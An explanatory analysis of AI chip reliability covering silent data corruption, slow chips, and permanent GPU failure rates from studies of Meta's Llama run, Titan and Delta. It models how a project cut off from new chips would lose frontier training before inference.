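Inference doesn't change the weights, so a momentary error usually affects only the requests in progress. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested the effect of flipping single bits in a medical model's calculations. Flips in the lower 24 of 32 bits had no effect, while those in the upper eight changed the model's multiple-choice answer in 5.8% of trials and its text in 84.9%.

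An error that stays in memory reaches more users, because one wrong value in a shared KV cache affects every later request that reads it. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) measured how often the resulting changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. For one type of bit flip, they did so 2% of the time in coding, 6% in multiple-choice reasoning and 59% in short factual questions.

Bit-flip tests may understate the harm from real defects. In simulations of a GPU's circuits, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that single-bit flips were a minority of bit-flip errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that average accuracy was slightly lower after flipping two bits in the same weight than after flipping one (61.9 versus 64.0).

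If an error corrupts a replica's copy of the weights, every answer from that replica is suspect until it reloads them. A permanently defective chip will keep making errors after the reload. Meta warns that such a chip can give thousands of users wrong results, and that the operator can't safely use the affected cluster until engineers find the faulty node. But in a fleet of 100 independent replicas, one bad chip affects about 1% of answers, and removing its node solves the problem for future users. If an error during training leaves a corrupted weight in the finished model, every replica that loads the model gets that weight, including replicas on healthy chips.

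### Slow chips

A chip can also compute correctly but slowly. Engineers call such chips stragglers, and they too can go unnoticed, since the job keeps running and its results are right. *GUARD*, a paper on detecting stragglers, notes that standard health checks mostly test whether a node works and often miss slowdowns.

If one chip in a synchronous run on 16,384 chips takes 10% longer on each step, the whole run loses 9% of its output, as much as switching off about 1,490 chips. In an inference fleet, the same chip would slow only its own replica, and the gateway could send that replica fewer requests. Large runs are also more likely to include a slow chip. If one chip in 10,000 is slow at any time, a run on 16,384 chips has at least one about 81% of the time.

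Salpekar and colleagues find stragglers by adding up the time each chip spends in exchanges. The slow chip has the lowest total because it arrives last and never waits for the others.

### Whether these faults grow with age

Some chips start to compute wrongly only after months of use. Ma and colleagues confirmed that several of their faulty nodes had been healthy at first. Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance found 25% of cases before deployment, 25% in the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% around one year. Once a chip began making errors, its error rate usually rose. They attribute this to electrical stress gradually changing the circuits' resistance.

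We don't yet know whether a typical chip becomes more likely to develop such a fault each year. The ByteDance data cover only about a year and a few dozen chips at most, and don't show how many healthy chips of each age were in use. In Lei and colleagues' deployment, incidents fell from 13 in the first half to 5 in the second as engineers removed bad chips, so a fleet can become more reliable for a while even as its chips age.

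An isolated project might still get some use out of these chips. Zheng and colleagues examined four with faults in matrix multiplication, and all four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats tested. A chip too risky for training might therefore be good enough for inference, where its mistakes would affect only its own replica's answers.

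## How quickly do AI chips fail for good?

Operators publish many figures on how often chips stop jobs, but few on how many chips they have to throw away. The best recent count, from a university system, puts permanent losses at under 1% a year. An older supercomputer lost about 4% a year. Two more pessimistic claims circulate more widely. One is that 9% of AI chips fail each year, a figure that counts every interruption as a dead chip. The other, that a chip lasts only one to three years, comes from a single anonymous interview.

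After five years without replacements, an isolated project would have 95% of its chips left if it lost 1% a year, 62% if it lost 9% a year, and 3% if it lost half each year.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, worked out the 9% from the 148 GPU interruptions and 72 memory interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 405B run. With 16,384 chips, the annual rate is

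(148 + 72)/16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 9.1%.

Shilov then triples this to get about 27% over three years (25% with compounding).

The arithmetic is fine, but the 220 events are interruptions, not dead chips. Shilov notes that the GPU category also includes failures of NVLink, the fast connection between chips. One bad chip can also interrupt a job several times before anyone removes it.

Memory faults are often repairable. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips have spare rows of memory. When an error is too serious to correct, the chip marks the row as faulty and switches to a spare at the next reset. The job may crash, but the chip then works as before. A chip can do this up to 512 times, but it becomes a candidate for replacement when the affected memory bank has no spare rows left.

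The 9% figure could also miss a few permanent failures, such as chips that failed a health check between jobs. But it probably overcounts by much more than it misses, so it is best read as a rough upper limit for a fairly new cluster. Meta did not publish the number of chips it replaced.

### The one-to-three-year claim

Shilov's article also spread the claim about short lifespans. It quotes someone described as a principal generative-AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who said a heavily used GPU would last one or two years, three at most. Shilov could not verify the person's name, but found the claim plausible because modern AI chips give off 700 watts of heat or more.

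Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the quotation to a screenshot posted by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. Goedecke thinks the screenshot shows an interview from Tegus, which pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. Experts have a reason to sound confident in these interviews, because confident experts get more work, but the architect said only "I think" and gave no failure data.

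Operators' statements, however, suggest that AI chips can last five years or more. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, so the oldest were five or six years old. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, and Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports a similar claim from the research firm Alpine Macro.

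These statements are second-hand, and cloud companies have a financial interest in long lifespans, which let them spread the cost of chips over more years and report higher profits. The investor Michael Burry has accused them of spreading it over too many years. The statements also leave out what share of the original chips survived, and a server can stay in service after technicians replace every chip in it. Even so, the statements are hard to reconcile with a maximum life of three years.

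Some people who argue for short lifespans mean that chips quickly lose their economic value, not that they physically fail. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from a technology policy center, makes this argument. If a datacenter has limited power, its operator earns more per kilowatt from new chips than from old ones, and so may discard old chips that still work. The post nevertheless reports that A100s were renting for about $1.35 an hour in December 2025. An isolated project can't buy the newer chips, so it has little reason to discard the old ones, and the lifespan that matters to it is how long they physically last.

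### Seven years of data from Titan

The most detailed public record of permanent GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 GPUs at a time. Researchers still regularly use the data. For example, *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) used them to test a neural network that predicts failures.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed the 19,319 GPUs that entered service before 2016. They counted two kinds of failure:

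- In 1,127 cases, the GPU "fell off the bus", meaning that the server lost its connection to it.
- In 3,093 cases, the GPU had a double-bit error, a memory error that its error correction could detect but not fix.

The other 15,099 had no recorded failure of either kind. So 22% failed, though many of the rest left the machine before it shut down. Both kinds of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit board and often led to replacement. They are therefore a much better guide to permanent losses than Meta's interruptions, though not an exact count.

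*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), the original study of these data, covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. The 4,220 failures over that time amount to a failure rate of about 4% a year. The older boards must have had a higher rate, because the total operating time includes newer boards, which rarely failed.

More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions, so at least 11,000 were replacements. That is more than twice the number of recorded failures among the older GPUs, probably because Oak Ridge had to carry out three large rework programmes, one of them on the circuit boards, and replaced many boards before they failed. An isolated project with the same defect would have had to keep the suspect boards running, and more of them would have failed.

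#### Position and heat

Each of Titan's 200 cabinets had three cages of GPUs stacked vertically, with cold air blowing up from the bottom. GPUs in higher cages failed sooner. So did GPUs in rows near a wall, as a tendency, where heat probably escaped less easily. Height in the cabinet affected off-the-bus failures more than memory errors, which suggests that heat contributed more to off-the-bus failures.

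Goedecke reads the survival rates for the bottom cage from the original study's chart. More than 95% of the GPUs in that cage survived three years. After six years, the best positions still had more than 90% of their GPUs, while the worst had just over 60%. On average, the best positions lost less than 2% a year and the worst about 8%. If the worst positions also had 95% left after three years, they would have lost about 14% a year over the next three.

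Something other than heat, perhaps the way jobs were distributed, may also have affected failure rates. The best positions within a cage were nodes 2 and 3. Goedecke places them at the bottom, where the air is coolest, but Min and colleagues place them above nodes 0 and 1, in which case cooler air would not explain their advantage. Across the columns of cabinets, failure rates also more closely followed the order in which the network connected the columns than their physical order.

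#### How Titan differs from an AI cluster

Titan used Nvidia K20X GPUs, one per node, with 6 gigabytes of memory each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes or more, in stacks of memory chips that are harder to cool, and usually shares a server with seven others. Titan's users ran scientific simulations and data analysis, according to Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues in *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer*. A frontier training run can keep every chip busy for months.

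Today's chips therefore have more that can go wrong, but many of them have liquid cooling, which Titan's GPUs lacked. The resistor problem was also specific to one design, so we can't assume Titan's 4% applies to H100s. Still, Titan's failures show how one cheap part can shorten the lives of thousands of otherwise sound processors. A project whose chips all come from the same production run could have a similar problem.

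### Replacements on Delta

The best count of permanent failures in recent chips comes from Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers its 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start up and two H100s with memory errors they could not repair.

| | A100 | H100 |
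|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Observation period | 895 days | 146 days |
| Serious errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–3% |

The annual rates and confidence intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that chips fail independently at a constant rate. The H100 rate looks twice as high, but with only six replacements in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

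Delta logged about 3,700 serious errors for every A100 replaced. That ratio exaggerates how much errors outnumber permanent failures, because most of the errors came from the unit that manages memory access, and faulty user code can trigger those. Excluding all errors from that unit, there were still about 1,500 errors per replaced A100 and 42 per replaced H100.

If chips in the Llama 405B run had failed for good at Delta's H100 rate, about 20 would have died in 54 days. Those deaths would account for only about one in eleven of the 220 interruptions used to calculate the 9% figure.

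The A100 result is also strong evidence against the one-to-three-year claim. Nearly all of the A100s still worked when the study ended in March 2025, and many were probably about three years old by then, since Delta's logs begin in January 2022.

However, Delta's chips were under less strain than most. The A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and the H100s 41%, compared with the 60–70% that the anonymous architect had in mind. Liquid cooling kept their average temperatures at 40°C or below. About three-quarters of jobs used a single GPU. The H100s were part of Nvidia's GH200 "superchips", which combine a GPU with an ordinary processor, so they may fail somewhat differently from H100s in standard servers.

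Memory is the most worrying part of the H100 results. An H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 10 years on average, compared with once every 32 years for an A100. Most of the difference is because Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory and its A100s have 40. But the H100 can still replace only 512 faulty memory rows with spares, the same limit as the A100. These replacements failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s, even though the study followed the A100s for six times as long.

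#### Spare chips for downtime

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the Delta study, estimated that a large job would need 5–20% more chips than it uses. This range is easy to mistake for a loss rate, but it depends on how long recovery takes after each failure. A month-long job on 800 GPUs would need 20% more chips with a 40-minute recovery and 5% more with a five-minute recovery.

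The final version replaces this range with 5%, or 31 spare chips for a job on all 608 H100s, even though it assumes a longer recovery of 2.2 hours. With a five-minute recovery, 2% would be enough. These spares fill in for nodes that are rebooting or under repair, most of which soon return. On average, about one of Delta's 152 H100 nodes is down. If the 31 spares replaced only dead chips, they would last about six years at the measured rate.

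### Early failures, steady failures and wear-out

Engineers often describe the failure rate of hardware over its life as a "bathtub curve". The rate starts high as defective units fail, stays low through the middle years, and rises again as parts wear out. An annual loss rate is therefore reliable only for chips about as old as those in the study.

Delta clearly showed this early phase, with serious errors every 9 minutes across the system during testing and every 84 minutes in normal operation. A few bad chips caused much of the trouble. In the early version of the study, one GPU produced 99% of more than 38,000 memory errors of one type, and the fault lasted 17 days before anyone fixed it. Double-bit errors affected six of 848 GPUs, mostly during testing, and four had failed row replacements. The staff probably replaced these chips, so Delta may have lost about 0.5–1% of its GPUs to early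 defects. An isolated project whose chips have been running for several months is mostly past this stage.

Cui and colleagues found no clear upward or downward trend in the error rate during normal operation. That fits a steady middle phase lasting until the A100s were at least about three years old. But this finding is about errors, and four replacements are too few to show whether permanent failures were becoming more common.

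Titan shows what wear-out can look like. Failures of both kinds peaked at around three and a half years. Min and colleagues fitted them with Weibull curves, a standard way to describe lifetimes. In a Weibull curve, the failure rate at age t among surviving units is

h(t) = (k/T)(t/T)^(k − 1),

where T sets the typical lifetime and k sets the shape. If k is below 1, the rate falls with age, as it does when early defects dominate. If k is 1, the rate is constant, which is the assumption behind a single annual percentage. If k is above 1, units wear out.

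For Titan's off-the-bus failures, the fitted curve has k = 5, so the failure rate grows with the fourth power of age. A four-year-old GPU is 16 times as likely to fail this way over the next month as a two-year-old one. While the share of GPUs that have failed is still small, it grows roughly with the fifth power of age. Someone who watched these GPUs for only two years would have seen about one thirty-second of the failures that occurred by year four, and might have concluded that the GPUs hardly ever failed this way.

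The same could be true of H100s, the oldest of which are only about four years old. Amazon still has A100s in service, which makes mass wear-out before year five or six less likely for that generation. Goedecke also mentions an anonymous online comment about a university cluster that lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or less than 4% a year. This is weak evidence, but hardly any failure counts have been published for GPUs that old.

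### A plausible range

Large operators rarely publish replacement rates for H100s, and there seem to be no public rates for Nvidia's newer B200 and GB200 systems. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) discusses the GB200's unreliability and the downtime caused by its backplane, the wiring that connects the 72 chips in a rack. Without spare parts, one broken backplane could idle many healthy chips, so this downtime doesn't mean that chips are failing permanently.

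| Evidence | What it counts | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Replaced chips | 0.4% |
| Delta, H100 | Replaced chips | 0.8% |
| Titan, whole machine | Failures that often led to replacement | about 4% |
| Titan, worst positions in the coolest cage | The same, averaged over six years | about 8% |
| Llama 405B run | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% |
| Anonymous architect | Opinion | roughly 50%, if the average life is two years |

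The evidence supports a permanent failure rate of about 0.5% to 9% a year for the first few years. The low end is based on actual replacements of modern chips, but there were only six replacements, in a lightly used and well-cooled system. It also excludes chips that silently corrupt data. Retiring those would add about 0.3 percentage points a year if they occur at the rate ByteDance found.

The evidence for the high end as a typical rate is much weaker. Meta would have lost 9% of its chips a year only if each of the 220 interruptions had permanently disabled a different chip. Losses that high are possible for a bad batch or ageing hardware, as Titan's worst positions show.

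Reasonably well-cooled chips less than about five years old probably fail for good at a rate of 1–4% a year. The lower figure allows for heavier use than on Delta, and the upper one is Titan's average. There is too little data to estimate a rate beyond five or six years, when the main risk is that failures start to become more common.

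## With no replacements, how does each kind of work decline?

A project that gets no new chips would probably lose the ability to train at frontier scale well before it lost the ability to run a model. Training needs far more chips at once, so a shrinking stock falls below the training requirement first. The gap could be decades or only months, depending mainly on how large a training run has to be and whether old chips start to fail faster.

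The calculations below use a simple model made up for illustration. Its numbers are round, and it isn't a forecast from any study.

### The basic model

Suppose a project has N₀ chips and loses them at a constant rate a. After t years it has

N(t) = N₀e^(−at)

chips left. Training stops when fewer than T remain, and inference stops when fewer than R remain, where R is the number in one replica. Solving N(t) = T and N(t) = R gives ln(N₀/T)/a years of training and ln(N₀/R)/a years of inference. Inference therefore outlasts training by

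ln(N₀/R)/a − ln(N₀/T)/a = ln(T/R)/a.

The time between the end of one kind of work and the end of the other does not depend on how many chips the project started with. At a = 0.09, starting with twice as many would let it keep up each kind of work for another 7.7 years.

In a project with 100,000 chips, T might be 30,000, roughly the size of Meta's later training job, and R might be 320, the size StepFun gives for a DeepSeek-V3 decoding group. At a = 0.09, which matches the rough upper limit from the Llama 405B interruptions, training lasts about 13 years and inference about 64. At a = 0.30, a loss of 26% a year, training lasts about 4 years and inference about 19.

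In this model, inference counts as lasting until the final replica stops. The project starts with 312 replicas and has 93 when training ends. If the project needed at least 10,000 chips to serve its users, it would have too few after 26 years at a = 0.09 and after less than 8 years at a = 0.30. Inference would then outlast training by 12 years and less than 4 years, respectively, instead of 50 and 15.

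### Why the long tails aren't forecasts

A constant loss rate implies that a 40-year-old chip is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. That is a reasonable approximation for a few years in the middle of a chip's life, but not over 64 years.

A Weibull curve allows for wear-out. With typical lifetime L and shape k, the share of chips surviving to age t is e^(−(t/L)^k), so the stock falls to n chips after

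t = L × (ln(N₀/n))^(1/k)

years. With L = 6 years and k = 3, new chips would support training for about 6.4 years and inference for about 10.7. The gap shrinks from decades to a little over four years, because most of the chips die at around the same age.

The gap now also shrinks as the starting stock grows. With a million chips, training would last 9.1 years and inference 12.0. Steeper wear-out also narrows the gap. The curves that Min and colleagues fitted to Titan have k = 5 for GPUs that fell off the bus and k = 7 for the earlier of two groups of memory errors. If L stays at 6 years, the gap is 2.3 years with k = 5 and 1.5 years with k = 7.

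The decline would be hard to predict from early data. With k = 3, the project loses only 3.6% of its chips in the first two years. Anyone extrapolating from that rate would expect training to last 65 years, about ten times as long as it would.

Titan's operators had a similar surprise. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the machine at first had about one GPU failure a week, when the operators had expected one a day. Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the peak, after about three and a half years of service, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day. At that rate, it would lose 23% of its GPUs in a year, close to the a = 0.30 case.

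By then Nvidia had stopped making the part, and the laboratory couldn't replace every GPU. It eventually obtained enough newly made ones to replace 9,500, about half the machine's total. Nvidia chose which GPUs to replace using a model based on age, position and exposure to heat. The model predicted more than 90% of failures at the peak.

### Giving the best chips to the largest jobs

Some of Titan's surviving GPUs were less useful than others, a difference the basic model leaves out. The largest jobs suffered most from the bad ones, because technicians had scattered the new GPUs among the old and any large job ran on a mixture.

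Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a job on 4,000 GPUs. They assume that the 9,500 new GPUs have one failure a day in total and the 9,188 old ones have five. The job would then run for an average of 11 hours before a failure if it used only old GPUs, 18.5 hours if it used half old and half new, and 57 hours if it used only new ones.

The laboratory considered moving GPUs so that the new ones sat together, but decided that this was impractical and that old GPUs moved to hotter positions would fail sooner. Instead, Zimmer and colleagues reordered the list from which the scheduler picks nodes. The scheduler then gave large jobs nodes from the end with new GPUs, and the smallest jobs nodes from the other end. Jobs using at least a fifth of the machine had suffered about 55% of the failures from double-bit memory errors. Their share fell below 45% in the four months from August 2017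 and to 32% in early 2018. The mix of jobs also changed from month to month, so the reordering may not explain the whole drop.

An isolated project could do the same by training on its most reliable chips and serving users with the rest. This would reduce interruptions to training, but it wouldn't add any chips.

### How few chips can train a large model?

T matters more than anything else in the model except the loss rate, and 30,000 isn't a physical minimum. A run on fewer chips takes longer but can still finish if the training state fits in memory.

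*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter for training with Adam. This leaves out the precise master copy of the weights, which brings the total to the usual 16 bytes, the figure *10Cache* (2025) uses. Before counting activations, a model with a trillion parameters needs 12 terabytes at the minimum, which fits in 150 chips of 80 gigabytes, or 200 chips at 16 bytes per parameter. For inference, the same model's weights at 8 bits take one terabyte and fit in 13 chips.

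Actual training setups can come close to this floor. *Kimi K2.5*, a page of notes on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, quotes the model's developers as saying their software can train it on any multiple of 32 nodes. The smallest such cluster, with 32 nodes, has 256 chips.

Even 150 chips isn't a firm minimum, because the training state doesn't have to be stored in the chips' own memory. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) calculated that a trillion-parameter model needed more than 512 GPUs just to hold its state, and proposed moving much of it to ordinary server memory and disks. Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 chip, in a server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory.

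Their system keeps the weights, gradients and optimizer averages in the server's memory and sends the chip one layer at a time, loading the next layer while the chip computes the current one. On the backward pass, it sends the layers again in reverse order and returns each layer's gradients to the server, where the ordinary processor runs Adam. Training a 32-billion-parameter model, a chip of the same generation sustained more than 250 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of the peak speed Epoch AI gives for an H100. *OOM* (2026) describes a related system that trained a 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four H100s.

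Yuan and colleagues designed their system for fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. For a full training run, the practical limit is time. By a scaling rule that Epoch AI uses, training an ordinary "dense" model with N parameters takes about 120N² operations. For a trillion parameters, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶. An H100 running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second would need about 7,700 years. Divided among more chips, the same work takes:

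- 94 days on 30,000 chips
- one year on 7,700 chips
- 51 years on 150 chips

So T depends on the deadline the project chooses for a model. If it can wait a year instead of three months, T falls from 30,000 to 7,700. In the wear-out case, this extends training by almost two years.

Mixture-of-experts models need much less computing for their size. Kimi K2.5, for example, uses only 32.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Training usually takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 250 chip-years at the same speed, or roughly a year on the smallest cluster its software allows.

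Some developers already train large models on clusters far smaller than 30,000 chips. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model whose pretraining took about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), pretraining for its predecessor began on 1,024 H200s, and the developers added another 512 after several days to finish the planned computation on schedule. Pretraining took about 73 days and would have taken around 110 without the extra chips.

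R can also be much smaller than 320. The chipmaker AMD describes how to run Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its chips. The model's weights take about 1,561 gigabytes, and each chip holds 205 gigabytes of weights.

The table shows how many years a stock of 100,000 new chips would take to fall to each of these sizes.

| Chips needed | Example | a = 0.09 | a = 0.30 | Wear-out (k = 3, L = 6) |
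|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Dense trillion-parameter run in three months | 13 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | Inference at a tenth of the original scale | 26 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 7,700 | The same dense run in a year | 28 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 512 | Pretraining like that of A.X K2 | 59 | 18 | 10.4 |
| 320 | One large inference group | 64 | 19 | 10.7 |
| 8 | One replica of Kimi K3 | 105 | 31 | 12.7 |

A project that needs at least 512 chips to train would lose that ability only about four months before it lost its last 320-chip inference group in the wear-out case, and five years before at a constant loss rate of a = 0.09. If inference needed only eight chips, these gaps would grow to about 2 and 46 years. The claim that inference outlasts training by decades therefore depends on assuming a constant loss rate and comparing very large training runs with small inference replicas.

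A project also has a lot of computing left when it first falls below 30,000 chips. At a constant annual loss rate a, n chips will provide n/a chip-years before they all fail. At a = 0.30, 30,000 chips would provide 100,000 chip-years, in principle enough for 13 of the dense runs. In the wear-out case, the same chips would provide about 38,000 chip-years, enough for five runs. But to complete that many runs, the project would have to use every chip for training and none for inference.

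### How one dead chip can waste a whole group

So far the model has counted every working chip as usable. Many training systems need chips in complete groups, and dead chips break up groups much faster than they reduce the total. If a share f of chips is dead at random, a group of k chips is intact with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ.

With 1% of chips dead, about 92% of eight-chip servers are intact, but only 48% of 72-chip racks.

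Groups are also getting larger. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports that scale-up domains have grown from 8 to 72 GPUs, with 1,152 planned, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips.

| Chips in group | Intact with 0.1% dead | Intact with 1% dead | Intact with 5% dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| 64 | 94% | 53% | 4% |
| 72 | 93% | 48% | 2% |
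| 384 | 68% | 2% | almost none |
| 1,152 | 32% | almost none | almost none |

An isolated project would soon have 1% of its chips dead, after six weeks at a = 0.09 or six months at a loss of 2% a year. If the project used only intact groups of k chips, its usable stock would shrink at a rate of ka instead of a. At a = 0.09, training that needed 30,000 chips in intact 72-chip racks would last 68 days instead of 13 years. With eight-chip servers, it would last 20 months.

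Google's TPU clusters work partly like this today. Vasudev and Pichika (2026) explain in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* that one failed chip or link makes a whole cube of 64 chips unfit for the largest training jobs. Google calculates that at least 130 of the 144 cubes in an Ironwood pod will be fully healthy 95% of the time. Its formula implies that about 6.5% of cubes are unhealthy on average. If each unhealthy cube had just one failed chip, only about one chip in a thousand would have failed.

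Customers can still use the working chips in an unhealthy cube, and Vasudev and Pichika suggest running inference and research experiments on cubes outside the main run. A dead chip can therefore remove 64 chips from a large training run but only one chip, or one small replica, from inference.

Large inference groups are vulnerable too. With 1% of chips dead, only 4% of fixed groups of 320 chips would be intact. But an operator can usually assemble such a group from any working servers on the same network, and a smaller model needs only one server or part of one.

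### Training with incomplete groups

The waste is partly a software problem. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* proposes keeping a group with failed chips running on its remaining chips instead of dropping its whole replica. If two chips in a group of 32 fail, the other 30 divide each layer among themselves. In the paper's example, the replica then processes seven samples at a time instead of eight, so it finishes each step at the same time as the other replicas. With four failed chips, it processes six.

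The gradient exchange is harder to fix because it links chips that hold the same slice of the model. If one replica splits the model into 30 slices and the others into 32, the slices no longer match. So the healthy replicas rearrange their gradients into 30 slices before the exchange and back into 32 after it. They do this over the fast links inside each group, mostly while the chips are still computing. On a prototype with two eight-chip servers, the rearrangement slowed training by less than 1%.

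The paper also proposes racks that redirect power from failed chips to the working ones. With 15% more power each, 30 chips could do the full work of 32, and with 30% more, 28 could.

The researchers simulated these methods on a cluster of 32,000 chips:

| Method | Largest loss of throughput | Spare chips needed to keep every batch full |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole replica | 12% | 2,880 |
| Nonuniform tensor parallelism | 3% | 512 |
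| The same, with extra power | under 1% | none |

These results assume that broken hardware comes back within five days, so no more than about 0.4% of chips are dead at once. An isolated project would pass that level in 16 days if it lost 9% of its chips a year (a = 0.09), or in about ten weeks if it lost 2% a year. With 5% of chips dead, 81% of 32-chip groups would have at least one dead chip, and slowing down a few damaged replicas would no longer be enough.

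The project could then make 28 chips the standard size for every group. About 98% of groups would still have that many working, and at most an eighth of each group's chips would sit idle. The project could lower the standard again as more chips died. With this kind of software, the usable stock would shrink about as fast as chips die, so at a = 0.09, 13 years is a better estimate than 68 days. FailSafe does much the same for inference.

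Better networks could also reduce the waste. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) describes optical links that bypass faulty nodes and connect the healthy ones into rings of any size. It reports that the design wastes less than a tenth as many GPUs as Nvidia's 72-chip racks or Google's fourth-generation TPU pods. But a project would have to install such a network before losing its suppliers, whereas it could write new software afterwards.

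### Spare nodes run out

If no failed node ever came back, Epoch AI's buffer of 480 spare nodes for a million chips would be empty in a day.

In practice the buffer would last longer, because most failures are temporary interruptions. If the cluster permanently lost 1% of its chips a year, and each dead chip took its node out of service, the cluster would lose 27 nodes a day and the buffer would last about 18 days. At 4% a year, it would last four days.

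Larger reserves delay the decline for longer. *ACOS* (2026) proposes networks of cheap optical switches, with 64 active GPUs and some spare nodes in each rack. Its cost estimates include one backup rack for every eight. If technicians could use every working chip in the backup racks to fill gaps elsewhere, that reserve would cover losses for about 16 months at a = 0.09, or nearly six years at 2% a year. After that, the number of working chips in the active racks would start to fall.

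### Taking parts from dead machines

A project with no suppliers can still use its broken machines as a source of parts. Suppose each server needs eight working chips, which fail at rate a, and one set of other parts, which fails at rate b. Without any swapping, the share of complete servers after t years is

e^(−(8a + b)t).

If technicians can move parts freely, they can keep building complete servers until the scarcest part runs out. The share then becomes

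e^(−max(a, b)t).

With a = 0.04 and b = 0.02, 18% of servers would be complete after five years without swapping, and 82% would be with swapping.

Real technicians wouldn't do this well, because they would damage some parts while moving them and some parts can't be separated. Titan's technicians, for example, couldn't easily repair the faulty circuit boards and had to replace whole GPU modules. A project that could repair such boards would save many working processors.

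The formula for swapping also shows that the decline depends on whichever part fails fastest, which may not be the chip.

### Network equipment

Network equipment could run short before chips do. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour, even if the average link lasted five years. Cleaning or a reset would probably fix many such failures. But if they were all permanent, the cluster would lose 18% of its links in a year, several times the likely loss rate for chips.

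The faster links inside servers fail too. *From Detection to Recovery* reports five faults in these links over 55 days on 63 servers, or about one a year for every two servers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* traces most such faults in its cluster to failed switch chips. It is unclear how often these faults require a new switch, but if they often do, switches would become scarce sooner than GPUs.

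Losing network links hurts training more than inference. A server cut off from the fast network between servers can't take part in a large training run, but it could still answer requests over a slow connection if it held a whole replica of the model. If the links inside a server fail, each chip can still run a model small enough to fit on it.

### Power and cooling

A single power or cooling failure can stop every chip at a site, whether it is running training or inference. Epoch AI leaves power outages, fires and earthquakes out of its failure model. An isolated project has a supply of electricity by definition, but it can't buy a new transformer or cooling pump when one breaks.

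If a site had a 2% chance each year of a failure that shut it down for good, it would have a 77% chance of surviving 13 years but only a 28% chance of surviving 64. So even if chips never wore out, inference at a single site would probably end sooner than it does in the basic model.

Partial failures would still hurt training first. At 700 watts per H100, 30,000 chips draw 21 megawatts, not counting other equipment. If half the cooling at such a site failed permanently, a training run that needed all 30,000 chips would have to stop or slow to about half speed, while inference could continue with half as many replicas. A small replica is also far easier to move. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, so the project could move a few working servers to another building and keep running a model there.

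## Which kinds of training would remain possible on a shrinking stock of chips?

"Training a new model" can mean anything from building one from scratch to adjusting an existing one over a few days. A project losing chips would have to give up frontier pretraining first. It could keep pretraining smaller models after that, and could probably fine-tune existing models for almost as long as it could run them. Reinforcement learning can take even more chips than pretraining, but many of those chips run inference, so one can fail without stopping the others.

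### Pretraining

Pretraining sets a model's weights from scratch, usually by having the model predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The chips work in lockstep, either all together or within a few large groups.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, did this at a very large scale for LongCat-2.0. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* puts the cluster at more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens, which is about 10²⁵ operations at six operations per active parameter per token. It took millions of chip-days, and 50,000 chips would need 20 days for each million.

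Beam, an open model from the company Reflection, took about a third as much computation. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips in 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work.

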